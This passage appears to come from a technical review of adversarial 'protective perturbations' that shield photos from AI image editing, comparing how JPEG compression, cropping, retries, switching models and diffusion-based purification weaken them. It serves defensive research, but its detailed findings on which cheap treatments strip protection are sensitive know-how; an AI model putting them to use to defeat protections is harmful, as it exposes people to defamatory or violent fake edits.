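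These explanations don't account for everything Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saw. Gaussian blur, rotation and mirroring failed to restore editing, and median blur had at most a slight effect. If PhotoGuard's perturbation consisted mainly of fine detail, blurring should have removed it. The researchers point out that blur also destroys much of the picture, so the test can't show whether it did. JPEG is more selective, because it drops weak fine patterns and keeps strong ones such as sharp edges, whereas blur weakens both. Rotation and mirroring may have failed because the encoder responds to a rotated or mirrored picture in much the same way as to the original.

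### Success rates on FLUX.2

Grebe and colleagues reported the missing success rates in 2026. They ran all 300 of their editing tasks on FLUX.2 after each of several treatments. The protector had computed the perturbations without accounting for any transforms. The figures are relative ESR, so 1 means no protection.

| Treatment before editing | VETO, ε = 4 | VETO, ε = 8 | VETO, ε = 16 | DeContext, ε = 32 |
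|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Crop | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Resizing down and up | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Rotation | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| JPEG | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| JPEG, then resizing | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

At ε = 4, VETO blocked nearly every edit when the protected image was left unaltered, but almost none after any of these treatments. With 300 tasks and success rates near 80%, chance could move the ratios by several hundredths, so VETO may have given no protection after either a crop (0.96) or JPEG compression plus resizing (1.02).

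Raising the perturbation budget from ε = 4 to ε = 16 helped only moderately. It lowered relative ESR from 0.96 to 0.74 after a crop and from 0.99 to 0.87 after JPEG, while the measured damage to the protected image rose about sevenfold. Grebe and colleagues got much better results by hardening the perturbation with EOT.

DeContext was much weaker than VETO on untouched images but lost less of its protection when the images were transformed. This is partly because its budget was eight times as large as VETO's smallest. Budget isn't the whole explanation, because VETO at ε = 16 altered the image more than DeContext did (LPIPS of 0.382 against 0.223) and still lost more of its protection to resizing and rotation.

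Grebe and colleagues also ran DeContext for 100 search steps, whereas Shen and colleagues had used 800. On a sample of 30 images, the longer search cut the success rate of edits at ε = 32 from 40% to 7%, but it also more than doubled the measured damage and took over 22 minutes per image. DeContext can therefore do better on untouched images than its 100-step result. It is not known whether the longer search would also help after a transform.

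Rotation removed most of VETO's protection, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had found that it did not help against PhotoGuard. They judged a few pictures by eye, and the two perturbations target different parts of different models. Neither team tested both perturbations with the same rotation, so it remains unclear why the results differ.

### Combining transforms

Two transforms are complementary if one removes parts of the perturbation that the other leaves behind. In Grebe and colleagues' test, JPEG was the most effective single treatment in every column of the results table. Adding resizing to JPEG raised relative ESR by 0.03 to 0.05 for VETO and lowered it by 0.01 for DeContext. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

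At ε = 4, the first transform left almost nothing for a second to remove. JPEG and resizing also overlap because both act mainly on fine detail. Combining the rounding of JPEG with the misalignment of a crop would better test whether combinations matter.

Grebe and colleagues chose JPEG plus resizing for a different reason, to approximate what social media sites do to uploaded pictures. If the approximation is accurate, a faint perturbation that hasn't been hardened against these transforms could stop working as soon as its owner posts the image, before anyone tries to defeat it.

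An unauthorised editor can also try several transforms separately. Against DeContext, JPEG alone gave 0.82, and the other transforms could raise the total towards 1 if they worked on images where JPEG failed. The published averages don't show whether they did.

### Testing at one fixed strength

The researchers used a single crop, resizing factor, rotation angle and compression level for all 300 images, and the same seeds for every method. This makes the comparison between protections fair, but it leaves out the unauthorised editor's ability to choose the strength of the transforms, which matters in practice.

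In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' examples, very light compression left enough of the perturbation to spoil the edit, while somewhat heavier compression let the edit through. Too much compression would ruin the picture. Since the editor can try several levels, a result at one strength is best read as a lower limit on the editor's success, which can show that a protection fails but not that it works. DeContext's 0.61 after resizing might rise with a different factor, while VETO's 0.99 after JPEG has almost no room to rise.

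Testing a transform at badly chosen strengths can also make a protection look more effective than it is. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues criticise the original evaluation of Glaze for testing only three levels of compression, all very heavy. Compression that heavy might damage a painting so much that a model couldn't copy its style even without the protection, so the protection would seem to have survived. They recommend testing lighter compression too.

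Relative ESR corrects for this kind of damage, so it can equal 1 even when a treatment makes edits less likely to succeed. If a treatment halved the success rate for both protected and unprotected images, relative ESR would still be 1, but the unauthorised editor would have lost half the usable edits.

### Protections whose developers report resilience

Choi and colleagues write that DiffusionGuard remains effective after JPEG compression, cropping and resizing, and AdverseCleaner, a filter made to remove adversarial perturbations. One of their measures is CLIP directional similarity, which checks whether the picture changed in the direction the instruction asked for, so a low score favours the protector. It uses a model that represents pictures and text in the same way.

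With the mask that the protector had planned for, edits of unprotected images scored 24.40 and edits of images protected with DiffusionGuard scored 18.95, a drop of 5.45. The DiffusionGuard score rose to 21.61 after the mildest of four levels of compression and to 23.51 after the heaviest, only 0.89 below the unprotected score. Four rival protections scored between 23.57 and 23.92 after the heaviest compression. DiffusionGuard was still ahead of them, as Choi and colleagues say, but none of the five had much effect by then.

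DiffusionGuard's score after cropping looks better, at 21.24, but cropping also lowered the scores of methods that had hardly protected the image. AdvDM's score fell from 23.77 without treatment to 22.22 after the crop, although cropping is supposed to weaken a perturbation. Cropping probably lowers this score whether or not an image is protected. The four other methods all scored between 22.12 and 22.39 after the crop, so DiffusionGuard's real advantage is probably nearer 1 point than 3.

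Choi and colleagues don't report scores for unprotected images after the same treatments, which they would need to separate the two effects. On ImageReward, for example, a measure they use that imitates human preferences, edits of unprotected, uncompressed images scored −1.365. Edits of images protected with DiffusionGuard and then heavily compressed scored better, at −1.169. Protecting and then compressing a picture is unlikely to make it easier to edit, so compression itself probably shifts the score.

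*Targeted Attack Improves Protection Against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (Zheng, Liang and Wu, 2023) also lacks this comparison. Its method, ACE, steers the denoising network's prediction towards the same high-contrast pattern for every image. Zheng, Liang and Wu tested ACE at ε = 8 after compression, resizing and added random noise, both on SDEdit and on fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model.

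For SDEdit, Zheng and colleagues measured how much of the source picture's structure the output kept, on a scale where 1 means all of it. Clean images scored 0.88, and images with ACE scored 0.75 after JPEG compression at either of two levels. Mild compression alone seems unlikely to cause such a drop, so some of ACE's effect probably survived. But they ran SDEdit with an empty instruction and at a low strength, so their test measures how faithfully the model reproduces a picture and gives little evidence of whether it can carry out a request.

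The fine-tuning results are harder to interpret. The score estimates how bad the generated pictures look, so a high score suggests that the protection worked. Models fine-tuned on clean photographs of faces scored 20.66. Models fine-tuned on ACE-protected photographs scored 29.01 when the photographs were mildly compressed and 38.13 when they were heavily compressed. Zheng and colleagues take such scores as a sign of robustness, but they also observe that after heavy compression the model learned to reproduce the small squares left by JPEG.

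Adding random noise to the protected photographs had a similarly mixed effect. A little noise lowered the score to 17.24, below the score for clean photographs, so by this measure the protection was gone. Twice as much noise raised it to 28.39. The likelier cause is that the model learned to reproduce the noise, since the extra noise could hardly have restored the perturbation.

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, also claim that their protection is more robust to various methods for removing perturbations. The h-space is the innermost layer of the denoising network, where the model represents a picture's general content more than its texture. They search for a perturbation by alternating between training that layer on the protected image and changing the image to make the training fail.

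This could plausibly produce perturbations that depend less on fine detail. But Xu and colleagues designed and tested the method against people who fine-tune a model on several photographs of someone, so their evidence doesn't apply to direct editing.

### PREEMPT's more favourable verdict

In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) tested four protections at ε = 12 (PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM and SDST, a later relative of AdvDM) against compression, blur, cropping, mirroring and changes in brightness and contrast. They conclude that such routine processing is generally not enough to invalidate existing protections, which seems to directly contradict Grebe and colleagues.

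Grebe and colleagues transformed the protected image, edited it with FLUX.2 and checked the result. Tang and Bharati tested transforms without an AI edit, comparing the transformed image directly with the clean original. They measured similarity using networks that recognise faces, artistic styles or objects, and counted low similarity as a success for the protector.

On this scale, an image protected with AdvDM scored 0.872 before any transform, which reflects how much the perturbation changes the image as measured by a recognition network. The score was 0.874 after milder compression and 0.872 after stronger compression, while clean images scored 0.988 and 0.975. The gap between clean and protected images therefore shrank from 0.128 to 0.114 with milder compression and 0.103 with stronger compression, so about 80% to 90% of it remained.

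This is good evidence that compression leaves traces of the perturbation that a network can detect. Detectable traces don't necessarily spoil an edit, though, and on FLUX.2 they mostly didn't. The protections and models also differ, so Tang and Bharati's results don't rule out that older perturbations at ε = 12 survive better than VETO does at ε = 4, but the transform results can't establish that they do.

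On clean images, compression left the similarity to the original at 0.975 or higher, blur at 0.971 and cropping at 0.940. An unauthorised editor who uses one of these transforms therefore loses very little of the original image.

### Several edits in a row

Tang and Bharati ran AI edits in other parts of their work. After a single edit with InstructPix2Pix, an older model that follows written instructions, clean images had an average similarity of 0.729 to the original. The average was 0.270 for images protected with AdvDM and between 0.453 and 0.469 for the other three protections. The perturbations clearly disrupted these edits, but Tang and Bharati had not transformed the images first.

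The researchers then applied four operations in a row. Some chains consisted of AI edits of one kind, such as four changes of style, and others mixed AI edits with ordinary transforms. They track what they call the protection survival ratio:

survival ratio after d operations = S(d) ÷ S(0)

where S is the similarity to the original. The ratio fell along every chain, which Tang and Bharati describe as protection degrading step by step.

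That reading is doubtful for perturbations. The protector wants low similarity after an edit, and Tang and Bharati count it as a success in their results for single edits. The ratio could fall because the protection is working or because the instructions required large changes. Clean images also drifted, to a similarity of about 0.49 after four AI edits of the same kind and about 0.64 after a mixed chain.

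The same problem affects their finding that the ranking of methods changes between one edit and four. They place Mist among the strongest after one edit, but an image owner would rank it last because it left images more similar to the original than the other three protections did.

Because similarity mixes the two causes, Tang and Bharati also subtract the score for protected images from the score for clean images that went through the same chain. The difference stayed positive throughout, meaning that protected images ended up further from the original than clean ones. This could happen even if the first edit erased the perturbation, because if that edit also ruined a face, the second edit would start from the ruined face.

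The timing of the drop fits this explanation. In chains of AI edits, the first edit accounted for 63% to 93% of the total fall in similarity, depending on the protection, compared with 44% to 52% for the first operation in mixed chains. When a mixed chain began with an ordinary transform, similarity barely changed until the first AI edit, then dropped.

Someone who edits a protected image in stages therefore gains little from the later stages if the first one fails. The mixed chains also suggest that older perturbations keep part of their effect after ordinary transforms, but this evidence is weak because some of those chains began with an AI edit, when the perturbation was still intact.

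### Five attempts at the same edit

Grebe and colleagues also tested retries alone. They gave FLUX.2 five attempts at each of their 300 tasks, using the same instruction with a new seed each time, and counted a task as a success if any attempt worked. For VETO at ε = 4, the success rate rose from 3.3% after one attempt to 7.3% after five. For DeContext at ε = 32, it rose from 31.3% to 51.7%. Against VETO, five attempts were far less effective than a single round of compression.

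If every task had the same chance p of succeeding on each attempt, the success rate after five would be 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 15% for VETO and 85% for DeContext, far more than Grebe and colleagues observed. Converting their percentages back into numbers of tasks makes the reason easier to see:

| Attempt | VETO: new successes among tasks still unsolved | DeContext: new successes among tasks still unsolved |
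|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 300 (3.3%) | 94 of 300 (31%) |
| 2 | 7 of 290 (2.4%) | 29 of 206 (14%) |
| 3 | 2 of 283 (0.7%) | 8 of 177 (5%) |
| 4 | 2 of 281 (0.7%) | 15 of 169 (9%) |
| 5 | 1 of 279 (0.4%) | 9 of 154 (6%) |

If all the tasks were equally difficult, the percentages would stay at about 3% and 31% across attempts. They fall because the easier tasks succeed early and drop out.

When p varies from task to task, the expected success rate becomes 1 − E[(1 − p)⁵], where E is the average over tasks. This is always lower than the rate for identical tasks with the same average p. If we assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve often used for probabilities, we can estimate how much it varies from the first two attempts alone. The estimated success rate over five attempts is then about 53% for DeContext, close to the actual 51.7%. For VETO it is about 10%, somewhat above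 the actual 7.3%, but that estimate depends on only seven new successes.

Part of the variation comes from the type of edit requested. A third of the tasks are ordinary edits, a third put somebody in a defamatory scene and a third add graphic violence. With DeContext, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 76% of the ordinary edits, 33% of the defamatory ones and 46% of the violent ones. With VETO, the figures were 13%, 3% and 6%. Even on unprotected images, FLUX.2 succeeded at the first attempt on 91% of the ordinary edits, compared with 75% of the defamatory ones and 77% of the violent ones. Some tasks that failed on all five attempts may therefore have been hard for the model regardless of the perturbation.

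Repeated attempts would also raise the success rate for unprotected images, but Grebe and colleagues don't report that rate after five attempts. Without it, relative ESR after five attempts can't be calculated, and it is unclear exactly how much of the remaining resistance comes from the protection. Somebody running a free model at home could also easily make more than five attempts. Against DeContext, nine more tasks succeeded on the fifth attempt, so the success rate had not levelled off.

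## Experiments with changing the editing model

Instead of retrying with a new seed, an unauthorised editor can switch to a model other than the surrogate, which is the model the protector used to compute the perturbation. The protection then works only if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also disrupts the new model. Zhao and colleagues argue that perturbations transfer poorly. The experiments mostly support them for unrelated models, but perturbations often still work on models closely related to the surrogate.

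### Why a perturbation may carry over

A rough calculation shows what transfer requires. When someone adds a small change δ to an image, the loss on a model g rises by about

Σ δ_i · ∂L_g/∂x_i

where the sum runs over all the pixel values x_i. A protector who uses a surrogate f shifts each value by ε in whichever direction raises f's loss. Where the same shift also raises g's loss, it adds to the total, and where it lowers g's loss, it subtracts. If all pixel values matter equally and the two models agree on a share p of them, the perturbation has 2p − 1 times the effect of one made for g itself. Agreement on 75% of values gives half the effect, and agreement on 55% gives a tenth. Two models with nothing in common would agree on about 50% by chance, so the shifts would cancel out. Real searches take many steps through networks that are far from linear, so these figures are only a guide.

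Latent diffusion models that share an encoder are likely to respond similarly to a protected image. The protector's gradient reaches the pixels through the encoder, so by the chain rule it equals Jᵀ∇_z L, where J describes how the latent responds to each pixel and ∇_z L describes how the loss responds to the latent. Two models with the same encoder have the same J, even if their other components differ. They also start from the same damaged latent, and the damage can be large. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) cites measurements in which the change to the latent was up to ten times the size of the change to the pixels.

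Related weights also help a protection carry over from one model to another. If a developer fine-tunes a model or stores its weights at lower precision, the result still responds to most images as the original did. Separately trained networks may also respond to similar patterns if they learn from similar pictures, but this helps less than related weights do.

A perturbation is less likely to transfer if the second model has a different encoder or none at all. The design of the denoising network can also matter. Stable Diffusion uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again, while newer editors use transformers that retrieve details of the source image through attention. A perturbation that spoils a U-Net's noise prediction may not disrupt this retrieval. FIBO-Edit also uses a structured description of the source image, which a separate model writes before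 the edit. Grebe and colleagues suggest that this description may help FIBO-Edit recover details that the perturbation was meant to hide.

### From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.0

Zhao and colleagues computed six protections against the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that edits with a mask, at ε = 16. They ran 2,100 editing tasks on that model and on the equivalent 2.0 version. PSNR and FID compare edits of protected images with edits of the originals, so a low PSNR and a high FID indicate stronger protection. The last two columns show how far protection lowered the average ImageReward score, relative to unprotected images on the same model.

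| Protection | PSNR, 1.5 | PSNR, 2.0 | FID, 1.5 | FID, 2.0 | ImageReward drop, 1.5 | ImageReward drop, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 13.87 | 78.8 | 67.4 | 0.320 | 0.268 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 14.18 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 0.351 | 0.357 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 14.20 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 0.355 | 0.353 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 15.32 | 53.5 | 45.8 | 0.562 | 0.379 |
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 15.09 | 60.4 | 56.1 | 0.076 | 0.132 |
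| SDS | 16.03 | 15.66 | 42.6 | 40.6 | 0.140 | 0.146 |

Judged by PSNR, the six protections disrupted version 2.0 about as much as the model they targeted, and four of them disrupted it slightly more. All six changed the edits far more than ordinary compression did. Compressing an unprotected image before editing gave a PSNR of about 22 on both versions.

The other measures show some losses. FID fell by about 14% for AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard, and by 3% to 7% for the rest. DiffusionGuard also lost a third of its effect on ImageReward, while PhotoGuard and Mist lost almost nothing. This pattern fits the encoder explanation. In this test PhotoGuard targeted only the encoder, so its perturbation could carry over only if version 2.0's encoder responded to it similarly. Mist also targets the encoder. DiffusionGuard targets the first denoising step, and the developers of version 2.0 trained that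 model's denoising network from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that all six protections substantially degrade editing on version 2.0. Yet they see an "inherent cross model weakness" in the rise of DiffusionGuard's PSNR from 15.24 to 15.32, a 2% change in the mean squared difference. They later conclude that current protections work only when the editing model matches the surrogate, which their own results for version 2.0 contradict.

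Choi and colleagues ran a similar test with DiffusionGuard and four rivals, using the same tasks and perturbation budget. They treat version 2.0 as a different model family because it was trained separately. They write that DiffusionGuard maintains its effectiveness there, but their scores suggest a considerable loss. With the mask the protector had planned for, DiffusionGuard's lead over PhotoGuard in CLIP directional similarity shrank from 2.2 points on the original model to 0.5 on version 2.0. With other masks, DiffusionGuard fell behind SDS.

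Choi and colleagues give no score for unprotected images on version 2.0, so the remaining protection is hard to measure. On the original model, AdvDM barely changed this score, lowering it from 24.40 for unprotected images to 23.77. AdvDM scored 22.88 on version 2.0, which suggests that the newer model produces lower scores whether or not an image is protected. If so, DiffusionGuard's score of 21.64 on version 2.0 probably reflects less than half of the 5.45-point effect it had on the original model.

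The two teams' PSNR results also differ. Averaged over all masks, Choi and colleagues' figure for DiffusionGuard rose from 13.1 on the original model to 15.1 on version 2.0, a clear loss of protection that Zhao and colleagues did not find. The teams' figures for version 2.0 are close, so Choi and colleagues' perturbation may have fitted its surrogate model more closely without the extra disruption carrying over to version 2.0. Choi and colleagues ran each search for 90 seconds on a fast processor, while Zhao and colleagues stopped after 100 steps. But a closer fit can't explain the results for Mist, where the teams' figures nearly match on the original model (14.5 and 14.6) and differ on version 2.0 (16.1 and 14.2).

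In both studies, the protection still had a substantial effect on version 2.0, though it is unclear how much of its original strength remained. An unauthorised editor therefore can't necessarily defeat it by waiting for a better model. A new release helps the editor only if its developers change whatever the perturbation exploits, and retraining the denoising network from scratch wasn't enough to restore normal editing.

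### Variants of FLUX.2

People who run open models at home often use modified copies. Grebe and colleagues tested whether VETO still works on such copies. They computed perturbations at ε = 4 on a quantised FLUX.2, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory, and reused them unchanged on four other models. Each model attempted all 300 editing tasks.

| Model | ESR, unprotected | ESR, protected | Relative ESR |
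|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised FLUX.2 (the surrogate) | 81.0% | 3.3% | 0.04 |
| Full-precision FLUX.2 | 76.7% | 6.0% | 0.08 |
| Distilled variant (fewer steps per image) | 76.7% | 4.3% | 0.06 |
| Variant trained on a painter's style | 66.7% | 1.3% | 0.02 |
| Klein-4B, a smaller model | 70.0% | 4.3% | 0.06 |

The perturbation blocked at least 92% of the edits that would otherwise have succeeded on each model. Despite the perturbation, 18 edits succeeded on the full-precision model, the most of any model, compared with 10 on the surrogate. A difference of eight edits in 300 could easily be due to chance.

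The distilled and restyled variants are FLUX.2 with a small trained add-on, so transfer to them is unsurprising. Klein-4B is stronger evidence of transfer because, although it belongs to the same family, it doesn't descend directly from the surrogate and has roughly an eighth as many parameters. Grebe and colleagues didn't investigate which shared feature makes the perturbation work on Klein-4B.

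JPEG compression almost completely defeated these same faint perturbations. A perturbation can thus still work after large changes to the model's weights but fail after small changes to the image. One plausible reason is that related models respond to the same pixel patterns, which compression destroys. Someone whose edit fails on FLUX.2 would gain much more by compressing the image than by downloading another variant.

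The test covers only VETO at one perturbation budget. Grebe and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for DeContext or PhotoGuard, so other protections might transfer to these variants better or worse.

### Models that work directly on pixels

Some diffusion models have no encoder and add and remove noise directly in the pixels, which takes more computation at a given resolution. Xue and Chen noticed that researchers had tested protections almost entirely on latent models, so they tried the usual attack on both kinds. For each model, they computed perturbations that raised its own training loss, then edited the images with SDEdit. The table shows the FID of the edits, with higher values favouring the protector.

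| Model | Works on | Unprotected | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latents | 44 | 114 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | 45 | 113 | 226 |
| DiT (a transformer) | Latents | 131 | 167 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, first stage | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 86 |

The latent models produced much worse edits, while the pixel-space models' edits hardly changed. Attacking the whole editing process, as PhotoGuard's diffusion attack does, also failed on the pixel-space models in Xue and Chen's examples. Their explanation is that a latent model's encoder magnifies the perturbation, while a pixel-space model receives it at its original size, mixed with random noise that the network has learned to remove.

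The DiT results show that a transformer, like a U-Net, can be vulnerable. But DiT reuses Stable Diffusion's encoder, so the results for the three latent models don't show that latent models with other encoders are equally vulnerable.

Xue and Chen computed each perturbation on the model they tested, which gave the protector the best possible conditions. A perturbation made for a latent model is even less likely to work on a pixel-space one, so they use a pixel-space model to clean protected images before editing. One of their results may overstate the difference between the two kinds of model. The second stage of DeepFloyd IF enlarges a small picture and uses it as a guide, but they perturbed only the image being edited, not the guide.

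Shih, Peng and colleagues responded with a different attack in *Pixel Is Not A Barrier*. They add noise to the original and protected images, pass both through the model's U-Net and compare the responses in its middle layer, then adjust the protected image to increase the difference between those responses. They limit how far the protected image can differ from the original, as measured by a separate recognition network, rather than capping each pixel change at ε.

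In each test, Shih and colleagues compared edits of 30 protected images with edits of the originals, on a similarity scale where 1 means no difference. For a pixel-space model trained on faces, older methods scored 0.96 and 0.99, and the new attack scored 0.62. For a model trained on churches, the older methods scored 0.91 and 0.93, and the new attack scored 0.76.

Pixel-space models can be disrupted, but less easily than latent models, against which the same attack scored 0.44 on faces and 0.47 on churches. The attack also damages the image more than most protectors would want. Protected faces had a PSNR of 28 decibels relative to the originals, below the 30-decibel minimum for ε = 8. A second version of the attack produced more natural-looking images, but its score on faces rose from 0.62 to 0.80, a weaker effect. Shih and colleagues concede that the visual quality falls short of what protectors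 achieve against latent models.

They also tested transfer between two pixel-space models with the same design, one trained on churches and the other on bedrooms. Similarity rose from 0.81 on the surrogate to 0.85 on the second model, so the perturbation lost about a fifth of its effect. This suggests that perturbations can transfer between models with the same design even when their training pictures differ, at least between two small models from the same developer.

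None of these results shows how pixel-space models would handle the requests in Grebe and colleagues' tasks. Tests with SDEdit mainly measure how well a model redraws a picture, and the models that Shih and colleagues used take no written instructions. DeepFloyd IF takes text, but its first stage works on images only 64 pixels wide. An unauthorised editor who wants a convincing photograph would need a stronger pixel-space model than these.

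### Latent models from different families

Most people looking for another editing model would choose a different latent model, but there is less evidence about how protections fare in that case. Zhao and colleagues edited images protected against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two newer open models, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image, and several commercial services. They report that every system produced edits comparable to those of unprotected images. Their main example moves a kitten indoors and seats it on a table. They show a few pictures and give no success rates, so the result shows that protection can fail to transfer to other models, but not how often it does.

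In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues computed PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist against Step1X-Edit itself and found severe distortion in its edits. The failure on Step1X-Edit is therefore not due to any general resistance to perturbations; disrupting the model evidently takes different pixel changes.

Grebe and colleagues' results on FIBO-Edit also suggest that editors differ in their weaknesses. When they recomputed PhotoGuard's encoder attack for each editor, a budget of 12 reduced relative ESR to 0.15 on FLUX.2, while even a budget of 32 left it at 0.55 on FIBO-Edit. Both editors are latent models built on transformers, so Xue and Chen's finding that latent models are easy to disrupt doesn't apply equally to all of them.

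The editors also differ in which part of attention matters most for protection. VETO normally disrupts attention in both directions between the source image and the output. Targeting only the attention that source tokens place on output tokens weakened protection slightly on FLUX.2, where ESR rose by 0.3 percentage points, and much more on FIBO-Edit, where it rose by 17.7 points. A protector who tuned a method on FLUX.2 alone could easily choose a version that works much less well on FIBO-Edit, even after recomputing the perturbation for that model.

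Grebe and colleagues don't report what happens when FIBO-Edit edits an image protected only against FLUX.2, but their results suggest that the protection would be weak at ε = 4. In a sample of 30 tasks, FIBO-Edit succeeded on 17 without protection and still succeeded on 8 when VETO targeted it directly at that budget. A perturbation made for another model would be unlikely to do better. They also computed a single perturbation against both editors, and it disrupted both, so protecting an image against one model doesn't preclude protecting it against the other.

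*UniDef* (2026) describes its method as a universal defence against unauthorised image manipulation, but Grebe and colleagues write that its objective is specific to denoising diffusion and needs adapting for models trained with flow matching. Such adaptations help only with images that are not yet online.

### What switching at random would add

None of these studies tested model rotation, but their results on single models allow a rough estimate.

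Picking one of the five FLUX.2 models in Grebe and colleagues' test at random for each edit would succeed 3.9% of the time, compared with 6.0% for always using the full-precision model. Trying all five would succeed on between 6.0% and 19.3% of tasks, depending on how much the successes overlap. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because successes clustered on the easier tasks when a single model was retried. Five attempts on the surrogate alone succeeded on 7.3% of tasks, so rotating among related models probably improves little on ordinary retries.

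One unrelated model could make a much bigger difference. If VETO's FLUX.2 perturbation had no effect on FIBO-Edit, that model would still succeed on 58% of tasks, as it does on unprotected images. Choosing randomly between the two models would succeed only about 31% of the time. The whole gain would come from FIBO-Edit, so sending any edits to FLUX.2 would reduce it. As in the toy game, random switching makes sense mainly for people who don't compare results, such as someone automatically editing thousands of images.

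FLUX.2 succeeded on 81% of the tasks with unprotected images, so in this example an unauthorised editor who switched to FIBO-Edit would still lose more than a quarter of those successful edits. This loss would disappear once an unrelated model could edit as well as FLUX.2.

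## Experiments with rebuilding the image before editing

Purification rebuilds a protected image with a generative model before another model edits it, aiming to remove the perturbation and keep the content. An unrelated model can be useful for this even if it edits badly. In the experiments so far, the best methods removed most of the effect that published perturbations have on editing, but they also changed the picture, sometimes more than compression does.

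### How noise and a generative model remove a perturbation

The method comes from research on classifiers. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which cleans an image before a classifier processes it. DiffPure starts by adding random noise:

x_t = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · n

Here x + δ is the perturbed image, n is the noise, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. A diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs then removes the noise step by step. The procedure is the same as SDEdit's, but its aim is to leave the picture as it was.

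*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes the added noise as submerging the perturbation, and adds that a model trained on clean images tends to move noisy images back towards clean ones. The model keeps the parts of the image that fit a plausible photograph and replaces the rest.

Nie and colleagues prove that D(p_t ‖ q_t), a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, falls as the noise level t rises, where p_t and q_t are the distributions of clean and perturbed images at that level. The same holds for any two sets of images, including photographs of two different people, so the theorem doesn't show that noise hides the perturbation before it hides the face. In practice, noise usually does hide the perturbation first, because the perturbation is faint and fine-grained while the shapes that make up a face are larger and stronger.

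Noise that "submerges" a perturbation doesn't erase it. Suppose a perturbation shifts every colour value in a 512 by 512 image by ε, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2ε. The noise hides the perturbation at any single pixel, but somebody who knew the clean image and the exact pattern could combine all 786,432 values, and the perturbation would stand out by more than 400 standard deviations. Purification works because the generative model isn't trained to detect that pattern, so a protector could still compute a perturbation designed to survive the purifier.

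### The cost in detail

More noise removes more of the perturbation and more of the picture. A second theorem by Nie and colleagues limits the damage. With high probability, the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most

‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂ · γ

where γ grows with the amount of noise and C₁ and C₂ are constants. With no noise, only the perturbation ‖δ‖ remains. As the noise increases, the other two terms grow, because the model has to invent more of what it draws. Nie and colleagues conclude that the best amount lies somewhere in between.

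In a test by Zhao and colleagues, an attack designed without accounting for the purifier reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%, and DiffPure restored it to 63.2%. On clean photographs, however, running DiffPure before classification lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 64.4%.

A rebuilt image has to preserve more detail for editing than for classification. A dog can still be classified as a dog if rebuilding changes its fur, but a fake picture of a particular woman is of little use if rebuilding changes her eyes. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* that DiffPure with a little noise left some of the perturbation in place, while more noise altered the structure of detailed artworks.

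Some evidence on identity comes from fine-tuning. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, trained models on photographs of 50 people and used face recognition to compare the generated faces with the real ones. Similarity was 0.465 for unprotected photographs and 0.256 for photographs protected with Anti-DreamBooth, which DiffPure raised to 0.428. For photographs protected with AdvDM, DiffPure raised similarity only from 0.246 to 0.362.

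The remaining gap could come from leftover perturbation or from damage to the faces. Of the methods they compared, Xu, Fang and colleagues tested only their own on unprotected photographs too, where it slightly increased similarity, to 0.480. It reached just 0.369 against AdvDM, so leftover perturbation is the likelier cause of its gap. Either explanation remains possible for DiffPure. Adding random noise without a model to remove it worked about as well as DiffPure against both protections, so the rebuilding step may matter less for fine-tuning than its developers assume.

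### Later methods and the ideas behind them

GrIDPure, proposed by Zhao, Duan and colleagues, adds noise in many small amounts instead of one large one. It cuts the image into overlapping tiles, cleans each tile lightly, averages the overlaps, blends the result with the previous version and repeats. Working in tiles also lets a low-resolution diffusion model clean a larger image. On images protected with AdvDM, GrIDPure's output had a PSNR of 30.6 decibels against the clean original, compared with 23.2 for DiffPure, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8 levels out of 255 instead of 18. Zhao, Duan and colleagues acknowledge that GrIDPure suits photographs better than oil paintings, because it can remove the texture of the paint along with the perturbation.

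PDM-Pure rebuilds the image with a large pixel-space diffusion model, because Xue and Chen had found that the usual attacks barely affect such models. To test it, they redrew images with Stable Diffusion, using SDEdit, and measured the FID between the results and clean images. A lower score is better for the unauthorised editor. Clean images scored 166 and images protected with AdvDM at ε = 16 scored 297. GrIDPure lowered the protected images' score to 200 and PDM-Pure to 161, slightly below the score for clean images. Purifying with a latent diffusion model did not help, with a score of 300. Xue and Chen attribute this to perturbations transferring well between latent models, so that they disrupt the purifier as well as the editing model.

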